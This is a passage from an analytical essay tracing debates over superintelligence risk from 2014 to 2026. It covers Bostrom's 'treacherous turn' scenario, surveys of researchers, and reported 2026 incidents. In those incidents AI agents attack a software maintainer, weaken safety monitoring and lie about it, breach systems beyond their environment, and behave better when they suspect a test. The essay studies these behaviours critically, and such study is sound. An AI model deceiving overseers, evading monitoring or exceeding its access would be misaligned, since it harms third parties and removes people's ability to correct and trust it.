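While people do the work, *O* stays roughly constant, and if *R* is constant too, *I* grows at a roughly constant rate. Once the machine does most of the work, *O* grows along with *I*, and growth becomes exponential. But if improvements also get harder in proportion to *I*, the two effects cancel and the growth rate is constant again. The pace of growth therefore depends almost entirely on *R*, which was as unknown in 2014 as Yudkowsky's *k* had been in 2008.

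Informed readers found this the weakest part of the book. *Taking superintelligence seriously* (Brundage, 2015), a largely admiring review, cites Hanson, who thought intelligence was just a name for having many good mental tools. On that view, there was no one place to improve it and no way for one project to outrun the rest of the world. Katja Grace, who studied technological forecasts, found surprisingly little evidence that spending more on a technology makes it progress much faster. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of neural networks, suspected that machines might run into a wall of complexity, which might also explain why whales and elephants are not superintelligent despite having bigger brains than humans.

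If these doubts are right, Bostrom's argument is much weaker. Several machines with badly chosen goals could still do great harm even if they improved at an ordinary pace, but people would see smaller failures first and have some chance to learn from them.

### The treacherous turn

The psychologist Steven Pinker later argued, in *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas*, that the scenario requires people clever enough to design an all-powerful AI but foolish enough to put it in charge of everything without testing it. He also took comfort in the idea that being smart is different from wanting something, although this is very close to the orthogonality thesis.

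Bostrom had already replied to the point about testing. In a passage from *Superintelligence* reprinted as *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, he describes a "treacherous turn," in which a weak machine cooperates to gain trust and be released, then stops cooperating once nobody can resist it. If a safe machine and a scheming one would both pass a test, passing it gives no evidence of which one a machine is.

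He also imagined a warning given shortly before such a turn, when people would have several reasons to dismiss it. Alarmists would have wrongly predicted disaster from automation for decades, and smarter systems would have a record of fewer accidents. Large industries and distinguished careers would depend on AI, researchers would be excited about their results, and the new machine would have passed its tests. People who propose to wait for clearer evidence assume that it will come as the danger approaches, but Bostrom gave a reason to think that the evidence might become more reassuring instead.

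The reply implies that no amount of good behaviour can refute the warning, because safe and dangerous machines would both be expected to behave well. This resembles the fault that Churchman found in research on extrasensory perception, but it is less serious because the problem arises only with machines that can plan a deception. People can still learn something from testing weaker systems. Researchers can also look for other kinds of evidence, for example by examining how a machine arrives at its answers, although they had few tools for doing so in 2014.

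### Overpopulation on Mars

Andrew Ng, then chief scientist of the Chinese web company Baidu, made the best-known remark in the dispute. In a February 2015 interview, Splinter's *The case against killer robots*, he said he did not work on preventing AI from turning evil for the same reason he did not work on "combating overpopulation on the planet Mars". He said some AI might turn evil in hundreds or thousands of years, but that this was so far away that he did not "know how to productively work on that".

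Ng argued for deferral. He granted that the danger might be real, but put it centuries away and denied that anyone could do anything useful about it yet. His evidence for the timing was that translation programs had been trained on far more parallel text in English and Chinese than any person could read in a lifetime, and still translated worse than people who had seen a fraction of it. He inferred that human-level AI would need very different algorithms, which was reasonable in 2015.

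In *Is AI an existential threat to humanity?*, a written answer on the website Quora, Ng went further. He saw no realistic path from AI to a threat to humanity, and he thought fear of killer AI was already leading policymakers to waste resources on "a phantom". That comes close to refutation, since a phantom isn't there at all. Yet in the same answer he wrote that everyone in his group hoped for a breakthrough in learning from unlabelled data, and that nobody could predict when it would come. A person who can't predict the next breakthrough has little basis for saying that the danger is centuries off. (Large language models later learned mainly from unlabelled text.)

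According to Fortune (2016), Ng said he did not object to people starting committees to study the question, but did not want to be on one. He had already served on such a committee, the AAAI panel of 2008 and 2009.

The comparison with Mars also assumes that people could deal with the problem as it developed. Settlers could do this with overpopulation, which builds up slowly and visibly. Bostrom disputed the assumption for superintelligence, which he worried might leave people no time to respond.

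Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, a co-author of the standard AI textbook, was the most prominent researcher on the other side. In a 2015 essay for the website Edge, he described work that researchers could start right away. A machine might learn what people value by watching what they do, a method called inverse reinforcement learning. The method looks for the goal that would explain a behaviour, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a goal and looks for behaviour that achieves it. A household robot that watches its owner make coffee every morning would learn that the owner values coffee, without coming to want any itself. Russell expected difficulties, because people are inconsistent and weak-willed and their values vary. But home robots and self-driving cars would need some grasp of human values anyway, so companies had a reason to pay for the research.

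This directly answered Ng's complaint that he did not know how to work on the problem. But it did not show that the method would still be safe in a machine far more capable than its teachers. Russell admitted that nobody yet understood how much harm a small error about values in such a machine might do.

Russell (2019) responded to the Mars line in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong* with a different comparison, a plan to move the human race to Mars without considering what anyone would breathe there. He also pointed out that if astronomers found an asteroid due to hit the Earth in 2069, nobody would wait until 2068 to start preparing. The asteroid example illustrates the point about timing clearly, but it makes his case look stronger than it is, because the astronomers would know that the asteroid was coming and what it was made of.

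### Brooks and the missing lizard

Rodney Brooks, an MIT roboticist who had co-founded the maker of the Roomba vacuum cleaner, thought the people worried about AI had misread its progress. In *Artificial intelligence is a tool, not a threat* (2014), he wrote that it was a mistake to worry about malevolent AI at any time in the next few hundred years. He argued that deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers, let a machine label a picture of a cat but did not give it an understanding of cats, or any intentions. The Roomba had about as much will of its own as any robot then on sale. It could steer round furniture and circle over dirty patches, but it did not know that people or houses existed. He thought that, with spectacular luck, the next 30 years might bring machines "with the intentionality of a lizard". Half a century earlier, Good had also regarded reaching the level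 of a lizard as the main hurdle, and had expected the step from there to a baby Newton to be quick.

Brooks (2015) explained the error in *Mistaking Performance For Competence*. People who saw a machine perform a task assumed it had the competence of a person who could do the same. When a person labels a photograph "baby with stuffed toy", we may assume that the person also knows where the baby is, how its limbs attach and how to pick it up. A program that produced the same label had none of this knowledge, and a collage of baby parts might fool it.

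That was a sound observation about the machines of 2015, and it identifies the biggest gap in Bostrom's case, which is that nobody could list the steps from an image classifier to an agent that plans how to achieve its goals. His reasoning about how such an agent would behave once it existed was not premature in Stent's sense, because AI textbooks had long described an intelligent agent as one that chooses whatever action best serves its goal. It is a short step from that description to the conclusion that the agent would have a reason to avoid being switched off.

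Brooks was less convincing about the date. He called the time scale a completely open question, citing a study of 95 predictions of human-level AI made since 1950, in which experts did no better than anyone else. He concluded that "no one knows, they just guess". Yet in the same essay he made his own guess that malevolent AI would most likely take centuries. His history of deep learning also suggests that experts are poor at predicting progress in AI. Deep learning took 30 years to grow out of an older method called backpropagation, and Brooks recalled that many researchers during that time had been sure backpropagation had no future.

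Brooks disputed when advanced AI would arrive and saw no use in acting now, calling worry about intentionally evil AI an immense waste of time. He assumed that a dangerous machine would have to intend evil, but Bostrom had not claimed this. The machine in Bostrom's example, which calculates pi, harms people only because they are in its way. Brooks's point that a machine would need hands or tools, and enough understanding of people to outwit them, is more relevant. It challenges an assumption that Bostrom's argument also needed, that a sufficiently intelligent machine would find the physical means to carry out its plans.

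In 2015, Russell answered those who foresaw no risk for centuries with an anecdote. In September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of the day, dismissed the idea of getting useful energy from atoms, and within 24 hours Leo Szilard had conceived of the nuclear chain reaction. The story shows that an eminent expert can be badly wrong about what is impossible, but not how often that happens. Russell chose it because the breakthrough came. Other breakthroughs have not come when predicted, such as nuclear fusion that would soon power people's homes.

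### Etzioni and the experts

Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, tried to settle the dispute by surveying researchers. He published the results in *MIT Technology Review* in September 2016, with a subtitle claiming that among the people who should know, "few believe AI is a threat to humanity".

He was answering a poll that Bostrom had used in the book. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, reported on questionnaires they had sent out in 2012 and 2013. They defined "high-level machine intelligence" as a machine that can do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. They asked by what year respondents saw a 10, 50 and 90 percent chance of it, how probable it was that superintelligence would follow within 2 or 30 years, and how good or bad the long-run effect on humanity would be. They polled four groups:

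| Group | Invited | Replied | Median year for a 50% chance | Mean probability of "extremely bad (existential catastrophe)" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants in a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 88 | 43 (49%) | 2048 | 18% |
| Participants in two conferences on artificial general intelligence | 111 | 72 (65%) | 2040 | 24% |
| Members of the Greek AI association | about 250 | 26 (10%) | 2050 | 6% |
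| The 100 most-cited AI authors | 100 | 29 (29%) | 2050 | 8% |
| All | 549 | 170 (31%) | 2040 | 18% |

Across all groups, respondents gave bad or extremely bad outcomes an average probability of 31 percent, and their median probability that superintelligence would follow within 30 years was 75 percent. But 115 of the 170 replies came from people who had attended conferences organised or hosted by Müller or Bostrom, and who had more reason than most to be interested in the subject. The most-cited authors are a better guide to the field, but only 29 of them answered.

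Their answers still carry some weight. In the worst case for Bostrom, all 71 people who ignored the questionnaire would have put the chance of existential catastrophe at zero, and the average for the whole hundred would still be 0.29 × 8, or a little over 2 percent. That is about the figure in the first section's example of a warning worth heeding. But a number picked from a menu in an online form is weak evidence, however eminent the person who picks it.

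Etzioni's poll was simpler. He quoted Bostrom's definition of superintelligence and asked only when "we" would achieve it. According to AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey*, AAAI sent the poll on his behalf in March 2016 to 193 of its Fellows, whom it elects for sustained contributions to the field. Eighty replied, or 41 percent. None chose the next 10 years, 6 chose 10 to 25 years, 54 chose more than 25 years, and 20 chose never.

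Etzioni's survey was a better sample of leading researchers than Müller and Bostrom's, with more replies and a higher response rate than they got from their most-cited authors. But Etzioni had not asked the Fellows about danger. He based his conclusion on when they expected superintelligence. He called anything more than 25 years away "beyond the foreseeable horizon" and counted Fellows who chose that answer, or who said never, as not worried.

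Allan Dafoe, a political scientist at Yale, and Russell attacked that inference in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* (2016). Russell had ticked "more than 25 years" in the poll and was amazed to find himself counted among the unconcerned. Bostrom would have been counted with him, since he thought the dates in his own survey were probably too early and had written in the book that no part of his argument required a breakthrough to be near. Predicting a date more than 25 years away does not imply that there is no risk. Dafoe and Russell wrote that the same inference would also justify ignoring the catastrophic risks of climate change.

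They also showed that the two polls agree. The most-cited authors' median estimate for even odds of a machine that could do most jobs was 2050. Superintelligence would come later still, so most of them would also have ticked "more than 25 years". Etzioni's headline could equally have been that 75 percent of experts thought superintelligence would arrive one day. His format also didn't record how likely the Fellows thought an earlier arrival was. A Fellow who saw a 30 percent chance of superintelligence within 25 years would naturally have ticked a later box, though a 30 percent chance is still cause for concern.

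Dafoe and Russell also presented their own side's numbers in the most favorable way. They correctly reported that more than half of the most-cited researchers who responded saw at least a 15 percent chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome. But only 29 of these researchers responded, so half of them is about 15 people.

Etzioni conceded little about the inference in his reply. He agreed that the debate should rest on data, complained that the media had misrepresented Bostrom's work, and said that time would tell. He apologised for quoting an anonymous Fellow who had likened Bostrom to Donald Trump, a comparison that was a very clear example of resistance in Barber's sense. Elsewhere his view was milder than his subtitle. He told Inverse that malevolent AI was reasonable to think about over 50 or 100 years or more. His poll supported his denial that the matter was urgent, but it could not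 support the claim that researchers saw no threat.

Grace, Dafoe and others asked about the argument itself in another 2016 poll, AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016). They surveyed researchers who had presented papers at two leading machine-learning conferences, and 352 of 1,634 replied. Some respondents read a short statement by Russell of the problem of misspecified goals. About 70 percent of these thought the problem was at least moderately important, and over 60 percent thought it less valuable to work on now than other problems in AI. Neither Etzioni's subtitle nor the more alarming headlines described these researchers well, since most accepted that there was something to worry about but were content to let it wait.

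### Grants, complaints and official verdicts

In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a charity in Boston, published an open letter calling for research to make AI "robust and beneficial". Thousands of people signed it, including Russell, Horvitz, Selman and the founders of DeepMind. The letter was easy to sign because it made no forecast and did not mention extinction. Yann LeCun, who led AI research at Facebook, also signed, though he often argued that machines would have no instinct for self-preservation unless people built one in.

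Musk then gave the institute $10 million. According to Brundage, $1.5 million of this was to go to a centre led by Bostrom. In July 2015 the institute divided about $7 million among 37 projects. For the first time, academics could apply for a grant to work on the safety of advanced AI much as they would for any other grant. The sum was tiny compared with what companies were spending on AI, but far more than the £4,000 Michie had once failed to raise.

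One of the recipients described the field's mood in *Artificial intelligence: where's the philosophical scrutiny?* (2016), an article in *Prospect* magazine. Bostrom had spoken at AAAI's conference in Phoenix that February. Some researchers complained on social media that the invitation gave him undeserved credibility, others called for an open mind, and most shrugged and went back to work. On a panel afterwards, Etzioni got a laugh by saying that the talk had contained no data, though he granted that the problem made this unavoidable.

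The article attributes the reluctance to the field's history. Early researchers had promised too much and funders had lost patience. Their successors won back respect by working on narrow technical problems and avoiding anything that sounded like hype. To them, a talk about superintelligence sounded like the kind of promise that had damaged the field before. This explains the neglect better than self-interest does, and it is partly to the researchers' credit. The history gave them reason to distrust talk that sounded like hype, but it has no bearing on whether a machine would have reason to disable its off switch.

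Two official reports appeared in the autumn of 2016. The first came from Stanford's One Hundred Year Study, the successor to the AAAI panel of 2009. The report found no cause for concern that AI was an imminent threat to humankind, and said that a race of superhuman robots was not on the horizon "or probably even possible". Russell later called this the first time that serious AI researchers had publicly claimed that human-level or superhuman AI was impossible, and complained that they gave no argument for it. He was right that they gave none, but the sentence is about robots "in the movies", so it may have been a careless aside. The doubt was also not new. At a 2006 conference for the fiftieth anniversary of AI, 50 of 123 participants voted that machines would never simulate every aspect of human intelligence, according to Müller and Bostrom.

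The White House published its own report, *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, in October. The report accepted the view of industry experts that general AI was at least decades away, and concluded that long-term concerns about superintelligence should have little effect on current policy. It argued that the government should do almost exactly the same things in the near term whether or not those concerns were justified: deal with the security, privacy and safety problems that AI already had, and fund research on its longer-term capabilities and how to manage them.

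This was a more careful case for deferral than Ng's or Brooks's, because it did not depend on knowing when the distant danger would arrive. It holds as long as the same precautions protect against both near and distant dangers. Work on making existing systems secure and predictable plausibly did protect against both in 2016. But a government that follows this advice also has to notice when the two dangers begin to require different precautions, for instance when a company is about to train a system that its own safety researchers would rather not build. The report did not identify any signs officials could use to recognize this.

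## What changed after 2022 and how far the warnings have held up

OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022, six years after the White House had advised against letting distant worries shape policy. Within months, two of the three scientists who had shared the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, for work on neural networks were publicly warning that AI might destroy humanity. Both relied on arguments that Good, Omohundro and Bostrom had already made, and had changed their minds mainly about how soon advanced AI would arrive.

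### Hinton and Bengio change their minds

Geoffrey Hinton did some of the fundamental research on backpropagation, the method behind deep learning. He left Google in May 2023, aged 75. Popular Science's *‘Godfather of AI’ quits Google to talk openly about the dangers* quotes him as saying that a few people had believed machines could get smarter than people, but he had thought this was "30 to 50 years or even longer away".

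Hinton explained the change at a conference that month, Sara Brown reports in *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI*. He had long assumed that computer models were less powerful than brains. Then GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, seemed to know a thousand times as much as a person, with far fewer connections than a brain has. Identical copies of a model can also run on many computers and share what each one learns, whereas people can pass on quantum mechanics only through long and painful teaching. Hinton worried that machines able to set their own subgoals would soon find that more control helps with almost any goal.

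The point about copies is a good reason to think machines need not stop at the human level, but it doesn't show when they might pass it, and a model that has read everything may still plan badly. Hinton has kept moving his estimates closer. In April 2025, according to PPC Land, he expected superintelligence within 4 to 19 years and said AI had developed "even faster than I thought".

Yoshua Bengio, who had once suspected that complexity might halt the progress of machine intelligence, gave a fuller account of why he had not engaged with the risks earlier. In his August 2023 essay *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, he recalls reading a draft of Stuart Russell's 2019 book on controlling advanced AI. He followed the argument but did not take in what it meant for his own career, and he carried on, "somehow looking the other way". He thought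 human-level AI was decades to centuries off, and the systems in his laboratory were too incompetent to feel like a threat. He also expected human-level AI to work quite differently from those systems, which would make it hard to design safeguards in advance.

The last of these reasons was strong in McCarthy's day but turned out to be much weaker in 2019. Bengio thought GPT-4's progress probably came from more computing power and more or better data, with no fundamental change in design. If so, research on controlling the neural networks of 2019 would have had a fair chance of applying to those of 2023. Nobody could be sure of that in 2019, but researchers who hoped their methods would scale had some reason to consider it.

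When ChatGPT came out, Bengio first looked for failures and found some, but within a month or two he was more impressed by how well it worked. He had also spent two years on a method he hoped would give neural networks deliberate reasoning, the main thing he thought they lacked. He cut his estimate for human-level AI to between 5 and 20 years, with 90 percent confidence.

He also described a motive for dismissing the warnings. Researchers want to think of their work as good, he wrote, so they brush aside the thought that it might be destructive or take comfort in reassuring arguments. He told TIME it was like believing that you had acted well all your life and then hearing that you had been building a bomb. This is resistance in Barber's sense, and people rarely report having felt it themselves. His testimony is still limited evidence, because people who have changed their minds may be too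 ready to see their old views as blindness, and Bengio added that biases probably still affected his thinking. A motive for dismissing the warnings also doesn't show that the warnings were correct.

Bengio made a more useful contribution a year later in *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously* (July 2024), which goes through a dozen objections, including the old one that it is too early to regulate a machine nobody has built. He replies that nobody knows when the machine will arrive, while laws, regulators and treaties take years or decades to set up. McCarthy and Ng had not compared the time left with the time needed to prepare. Bengio allows that progress might also stall for decades.

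He was less fair about the burden of proof. He wanted very strong evidence before anyone concluded that there was nothing to worry about, which a critic can hardly produce for a machine that does not exist yet. That demand is reasonable for deciding whether to spend something on precautions, but as a test of whether the warning is true, it lets the person giving the warning win by default.

### From a sentence in 2023 to a request in 2026

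On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement urging the whole world to make it a priority to reduce the "risk of extinction from AI", as with pandemics, nuclear war and other dangers on that scale. More than 350 executives, researchers and engineers signed it, according to Roose (2023), in *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn*. Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists Hinton, Bengio and Russell among them, along with the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. No leader of Meta had signed. IT Brew (2023) noted the absence of Yann LeCun, who led AI research at Meta and had shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio. LeCun had seen the same progress in AI but reached the opposite conclusion about the risk.

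The 2015 open letter had not mentioned extinction, so the new statement shows how far respectable opinion had moved. But the statement gave no probability, date or mechanism, so people who put the risk at 1 percent could sign it along with people who put it at 90 percent. Like Wiener in 1960, the signatories also proposed no specific action.

Employees of the leading companies were more specific three years later. *Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 statement with 1,171 signatories, including OpenAI's chief scientist and an Anthropic co-founder, reports that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research. The signatories feared that AI might then advance too quickly for people to understand or control the results. They wrote that no company or country wanted to slow down alone, and asked the US government to support an international effort to build tools for jointly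 managing the pace of the work.

*Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reports that in September several pioneers backed Paul Christiano, an Anthropic researcher who saw a "meaningful risk" of catastrophic and irreversible loss of control very soon. The Trump administration had largely resisted binding rules. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quotes the reply that America can't pause because China won't. That reply would apply just as well if the danger were near and certain, so it hardly refutes the warning, and it also differs from putting it off.

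### What surveys of researchers found

Surveys can show whether such people represent the field. In 2023 Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers, of whom 1,321 estimated the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median answer of 5 percent and a mean of 16.2 percent. The mean is higher because a minority gave very high figures.

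The same researchers' dates show how much such answers depend on wording. Their median date for an even chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people was 2047. For the full automation of every occupation, it was 2116. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) attributes this 69-year gap to framing. A machine that does every task better can presumably do every job, so many respondents can't have thought both answers through. The 2047 date was also 13 years earlier than the one from a similar survey in 2022.

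Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* objected that a survey question about extinction promotes the idea of it. A team at University College London (UCL) avoided this problem by asking an open question, "What worries you most about AI?". *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O’Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) presents the results from more than 4,000 researchers and asks whether a few powerful voices had misrepresented the field. The same team's article for Responsible AI UK, *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, answers no. Tech Brew (2025) reports that 54 percent of the researchers saw more benefits than risks in AI as a whole, 33 percent saw about as much of each, and 9 percent saw more risks. The team surveyed the researchers in the summer of 2024, before the first models that reason at length.

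The UCL figures don't contradict the 5 percent estimate, because a researcher can put the chance of extinction at 5 percent, expect AI to do more good than harm, and still worry most about disinformation, which is already here. The UCL survey shows what researchers were most concerned about. Dafoe and Russell made a similar point in 2016, when Etzioni mistook a forecast about timing for an opinion about danger.

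Survey results depend on who answers at least as much as on the wording. *Views on AI Existential Risk* surveyed people attending a public event on the subject at Harvard, who are hardly representative of any wider group. Their median answer to an adapted version of the extinction question before the event was about 50 percent, ten times the researchers' figure.

Most recently, in November, Sandle (2026) reported in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* that more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping development of the most advanced AI. In 2016, most of the researchers who read Russell's statement of the problem were content to let it wait. Opinion has very likely shifted since then, but the questions and samples differ too much to measure by how much.

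### Who underestimated AI progress

Deferral had always depended on a forecast that progress would be slow, and forecasters can be graded. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies prediction, brought together 169 people for a tournament on threats to humanity. Some were experts in the subjects concerned. Others were superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions on many subjects. By mid-2025 reality had settled 38 of the 172 questions. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability that each group had assigned to what then happened in AI:

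| What happened | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups gave each result a probability below 50%, and the superforecasters were further off every time. Multiplying the four probabilities in each column makes the full set of results about 65 times as likely under the experts' forecasts as under the superforecasters'. That ratio overstates the experts' advantage because the results are not independent. All four depend on how fast AI was improving, so they are closer to one piece of evidence than to four.

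The forecasters were too optimistic about some technologies. They expected hydrogen made with renewable power to cost $3.50 to $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50. They also expected machines to capture at least 30 times as much carbon dioxide from the air as the machines actually captured. Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and neither group's typical member beat a formula that extended the current trend.

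The institute found no significant correlation between accuracy on the settled questions and views about long-term risks, so the results don't show whose forecasts about extinction to believe. But the test is crude, because the accuracy score combines AI questions with ones about hydrogen and bioweapons. A person could have been right about every AI question and still have scored poorly. The tournament does undermine one argument for waiting, that careful and disinterested forecasters could be trusted to foresee fast progress.

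Surprises of this kind have continued. In 2025 the institute asked another panel of experts whether AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven mathematical problems with a million-dollar reward, by 2040. One quarter of the experts put the chance at 81 percent and another quarter at 30 percent, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the seven problems, was found with AI in November 2026.

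### Machines that surpass people

The first of the three claims behind the warnings, that people can build machines that surpass them intellectually, has held up well. Machines now surpass nearly everybody at mathematics and many kinds of programming. Whether they already equal people across most intellectual work is disputed and depends on definitions, but few informed people still call the idea far-fetched.

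The dates have held up badly on both sides. Time has refuted the early ones from Good and Yudkowsky. It can't yet refute Ng and Brooks, who put the danger centuries away, though their dates look much less plausible than they did. (The median answer to Michie's questionnaire was 2022, the year of ChatGPT. It was far too early for a machine with an adult's full abilities, but closer than most of the famous guesses.)

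Forecasters still disagree about when advanced AI will arrive. The Free Press Journal reported in October 2026 that Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, expects artificial general intelligence within two to three years. He defines this as a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities. In November, according to Digg, his co-founder Shane Legg put the chance of what he calls "Minimal AGI" before 2028 at over 50 percent, and provisionally at 65 percent. Two days later, in a debate published by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, the researcher Ege Erdil gave a 20 percent chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. His median date for full automation was 2040.

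Part of this gap comes from definitions, since Legg's minimal machine would be far less capable than one that beats every expert. Hassabis and Legg also built a company on the expectation that such machines are coming, which is a reason to discount their confidence somewhat. Even so, the sceptic in this group expects full automation in about 14 years, which would have been considered alarmist in 2015.

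Companies have begun to pursue Good's idea of machines that design better machines, but nobody has shown that it works as he described. Conitzer (2026), in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, notes these efforts and finds the idea plausible now that AI can program, do research and work coherently for long periods. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) warns against reading too much into AI's growing share of research. AI can do a great deal of work in a laboratory even if each round of improvements does not increase the capacity to make the next.

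Research also suggests where self-improvement may stall. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), a survey, finds that models improve by training on their own output where a computer can check the answers, as in mathematics and programming, and get worse where it can't. Models that grade their own work learn to exploit the grader. McCarthy's machine with the reward button had the same fault, which may slow an intelligence explosion as well as make one dangerous.

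### Goals and control

The second claim, that a machine's goals may differ from what its makers want, can now be supported with real cases rather than fables. According to the newsletter Planned Obsolescence, by 2026 there were thousands of public examples of AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) lying, cheating or getting around safeguards to complete a task.

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a cybersecurity test with internet access and without the usual safeguards. The institute reported in October that the model had submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the person who maintained it. The institute found no resulting harm. When it replayed the scenario and told the model that the target was a real person with no part in the test, the model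 attacked just as often. When asked separately, the model often said that such an attack would be harmful. Anthropic called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

By mid-October 2026, OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaviour by its agents, according to *Fortune*. In June one agent breached an Australian government health data portal, and the government did not learn of it until September. Two other agents treated routine instructions as permission to weaken OpenAI's safety monitoring, and one of them then falsely denied it. OpenAI told ABC News that this might be harmless over-persistence but that it had no satisfying explanation. Axios describes another case, in which OpenAI's agents left their intended environment and compromised Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI then paused parts of its development of new models.

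These cases confirm that machines can pursue a task in ways their makers never wanted, and that the makers can't always explain why. They also contradict Samuel's view that a machine's apparent intentions could only be its programmer's. But every agent was apparently trying to finish a task people had given it, and in the British test people had deliberately removed the safeguards. The cases don't show a machine seeking power for itself or waiting for an opportunity to take it.

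The evidence so far is mostly against the third claim, that people may be unable to correct or stop such machines. People noticed, investigated and intervened each time. But in the Australian case the affected government learned of it three months late, and the agents that weakened their own monitoring had interfered with people's ability to notice problems. The institute also found that newer Claude models attacked less and more often said they were being tested. The models may have improved, or they may only behave better when they suspect a test, which is the problem Bostrom described.

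### Claims that failed or remain untested

Some of the scenarios that accompanied the warnings were wrong, including Yudkowsky's idea that a few programmers in a basement might build advanced AI. More than a thousand employees of several well-known companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, and their work depends on vast data centres, much as Hanson had expected. People who dismissed the basement scenario in 2008 were right about at least that part of the warnings.

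The warning about a machine too literal to understand what people mean, like the sorcerer's broom, has also held up poorly. Language models usually understand what people mean, including what they leave unsaid. But Bostrom had expected a superintelligent machine to understand its makers and not care. The British test gives his version some support, since the model could identify the attack as harmful and still carried it out.

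No machine has gone from modest to superhuman ability within days. Progress has surprised people, but it has come through a series of models over several years. Planned Obsolescence, whose author is very worried about AI, describes the present world as extremely far from one in which superintelligence arrives as "a bolt from the blue". People once debated whether anyone would connect AI agents to the internet or let them run unsupervised, and they have since seen both happen. This supports the case for learning as one goes. A sudden jump might still follow if AI research became fully automated, and nobody can test that beforehand.

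The warning about extinction is also untested, and no incident so far has come close to it. In September 2026 CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* reported one insider's estimate. Such numbers are judgments about an event with no precedent. The incidents make some steps of the argument more credible, but the last step, from a machine that misbehaves to one that nobody can stop, is about as credible as it was in 2014.

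### Today's sceptics

The best-known doubters of the 2010s did not follow Hinton and Bengio. LeCun told *The Wall Street Journal* in October 2024 that fears of AI as a threat to humanity were "complete B.S.". He left Meta at the end of 2025 to start a company, believing that language models will never reach human-level intelligence. Etzioni told *The New York Times* in June 2023 that "hypothetical" was too polite a word for talk of existential risk. Brooks, who publicly grades his dated predictions every January, predicted in 2018 that a robot as intelligent and attentive as a dog would not appear before 2048.

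In 2023, Ng accused large technology companies of stoking fear of extinction from AI to bring in regulation that would hurt smaller competitors. In January 2026, he proposed a test for general intelligence in which a machine has to do several days of ordinary remote work as well as a skilled person. This improves on his earlier comparison of AI fears to worrying about overpopulation on Mars, because a machine can pass or fail the test.

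Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, made a more developed case in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They compare AI with electricity, which took decades to transform factories because people had to reorganise their work around it. After a method is invented, somebody has to build products with it, and hospitals, banks and governments have to learn to trust those products. This delay gives society time to adapt. They also distinguish intelligence from power, and expect people to keep control through ordinary means such as auditing, monitoring and limits on what a system may access.

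The argument allows for very capable AI, so the proof of the Riemann hypothesis doesn't refute it. It is strongest for medicine or law, where institutions have good reasons to move slowly, and weakest for AI research, where companies can immediately use the tools they invent. If automated research mostly speeds up laboratories and the rest of the economy still adapts at its own pace, Narayanan and Kapoor will have been largely right. The incidents of 2026 pose a problem for them because agents got past the kind of access limits they rely on, though people then tightened those limits.

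The two have also argued that estimates of extinction risk are too unreliable to guide policy. Planned Obsolescence disagrees with them about the danger but partly accepts this argument, because looser standards of evidence would probably produce more bans on vaccines than sensible rules for AI. It warns, however, that careful research can't keep up with AI. In 2025 METR, a group that measures AI abilities, found in a randomised trial that AI tools made experienced programmers slightly slower. When METR tried to study tools from later that year, the design broke down because participants dropped out or changed what they worked on to avoid doing their usual tasks without AI.

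Other critics object more to the warnings' effects than to their truth. Soon after the 2023 statement, Richards (a neuroscientist and computer scientist at McGill), Agüera y Arcas (of Google) and two colleagues made this case in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*. Governments pass only so many laws a year and attention is limited too, they argued, so making extinction a global priority would draw both away from surveillance, disinformation and lost jobs. They wanted research on extinction to continue but rank lower. The complaint is still current. Futurism's *Fear and Loathing* describes a writer's frustration at hearing Bengio discuss harms 3 to 20 years away without mentioning that fake videos already distort public debate.

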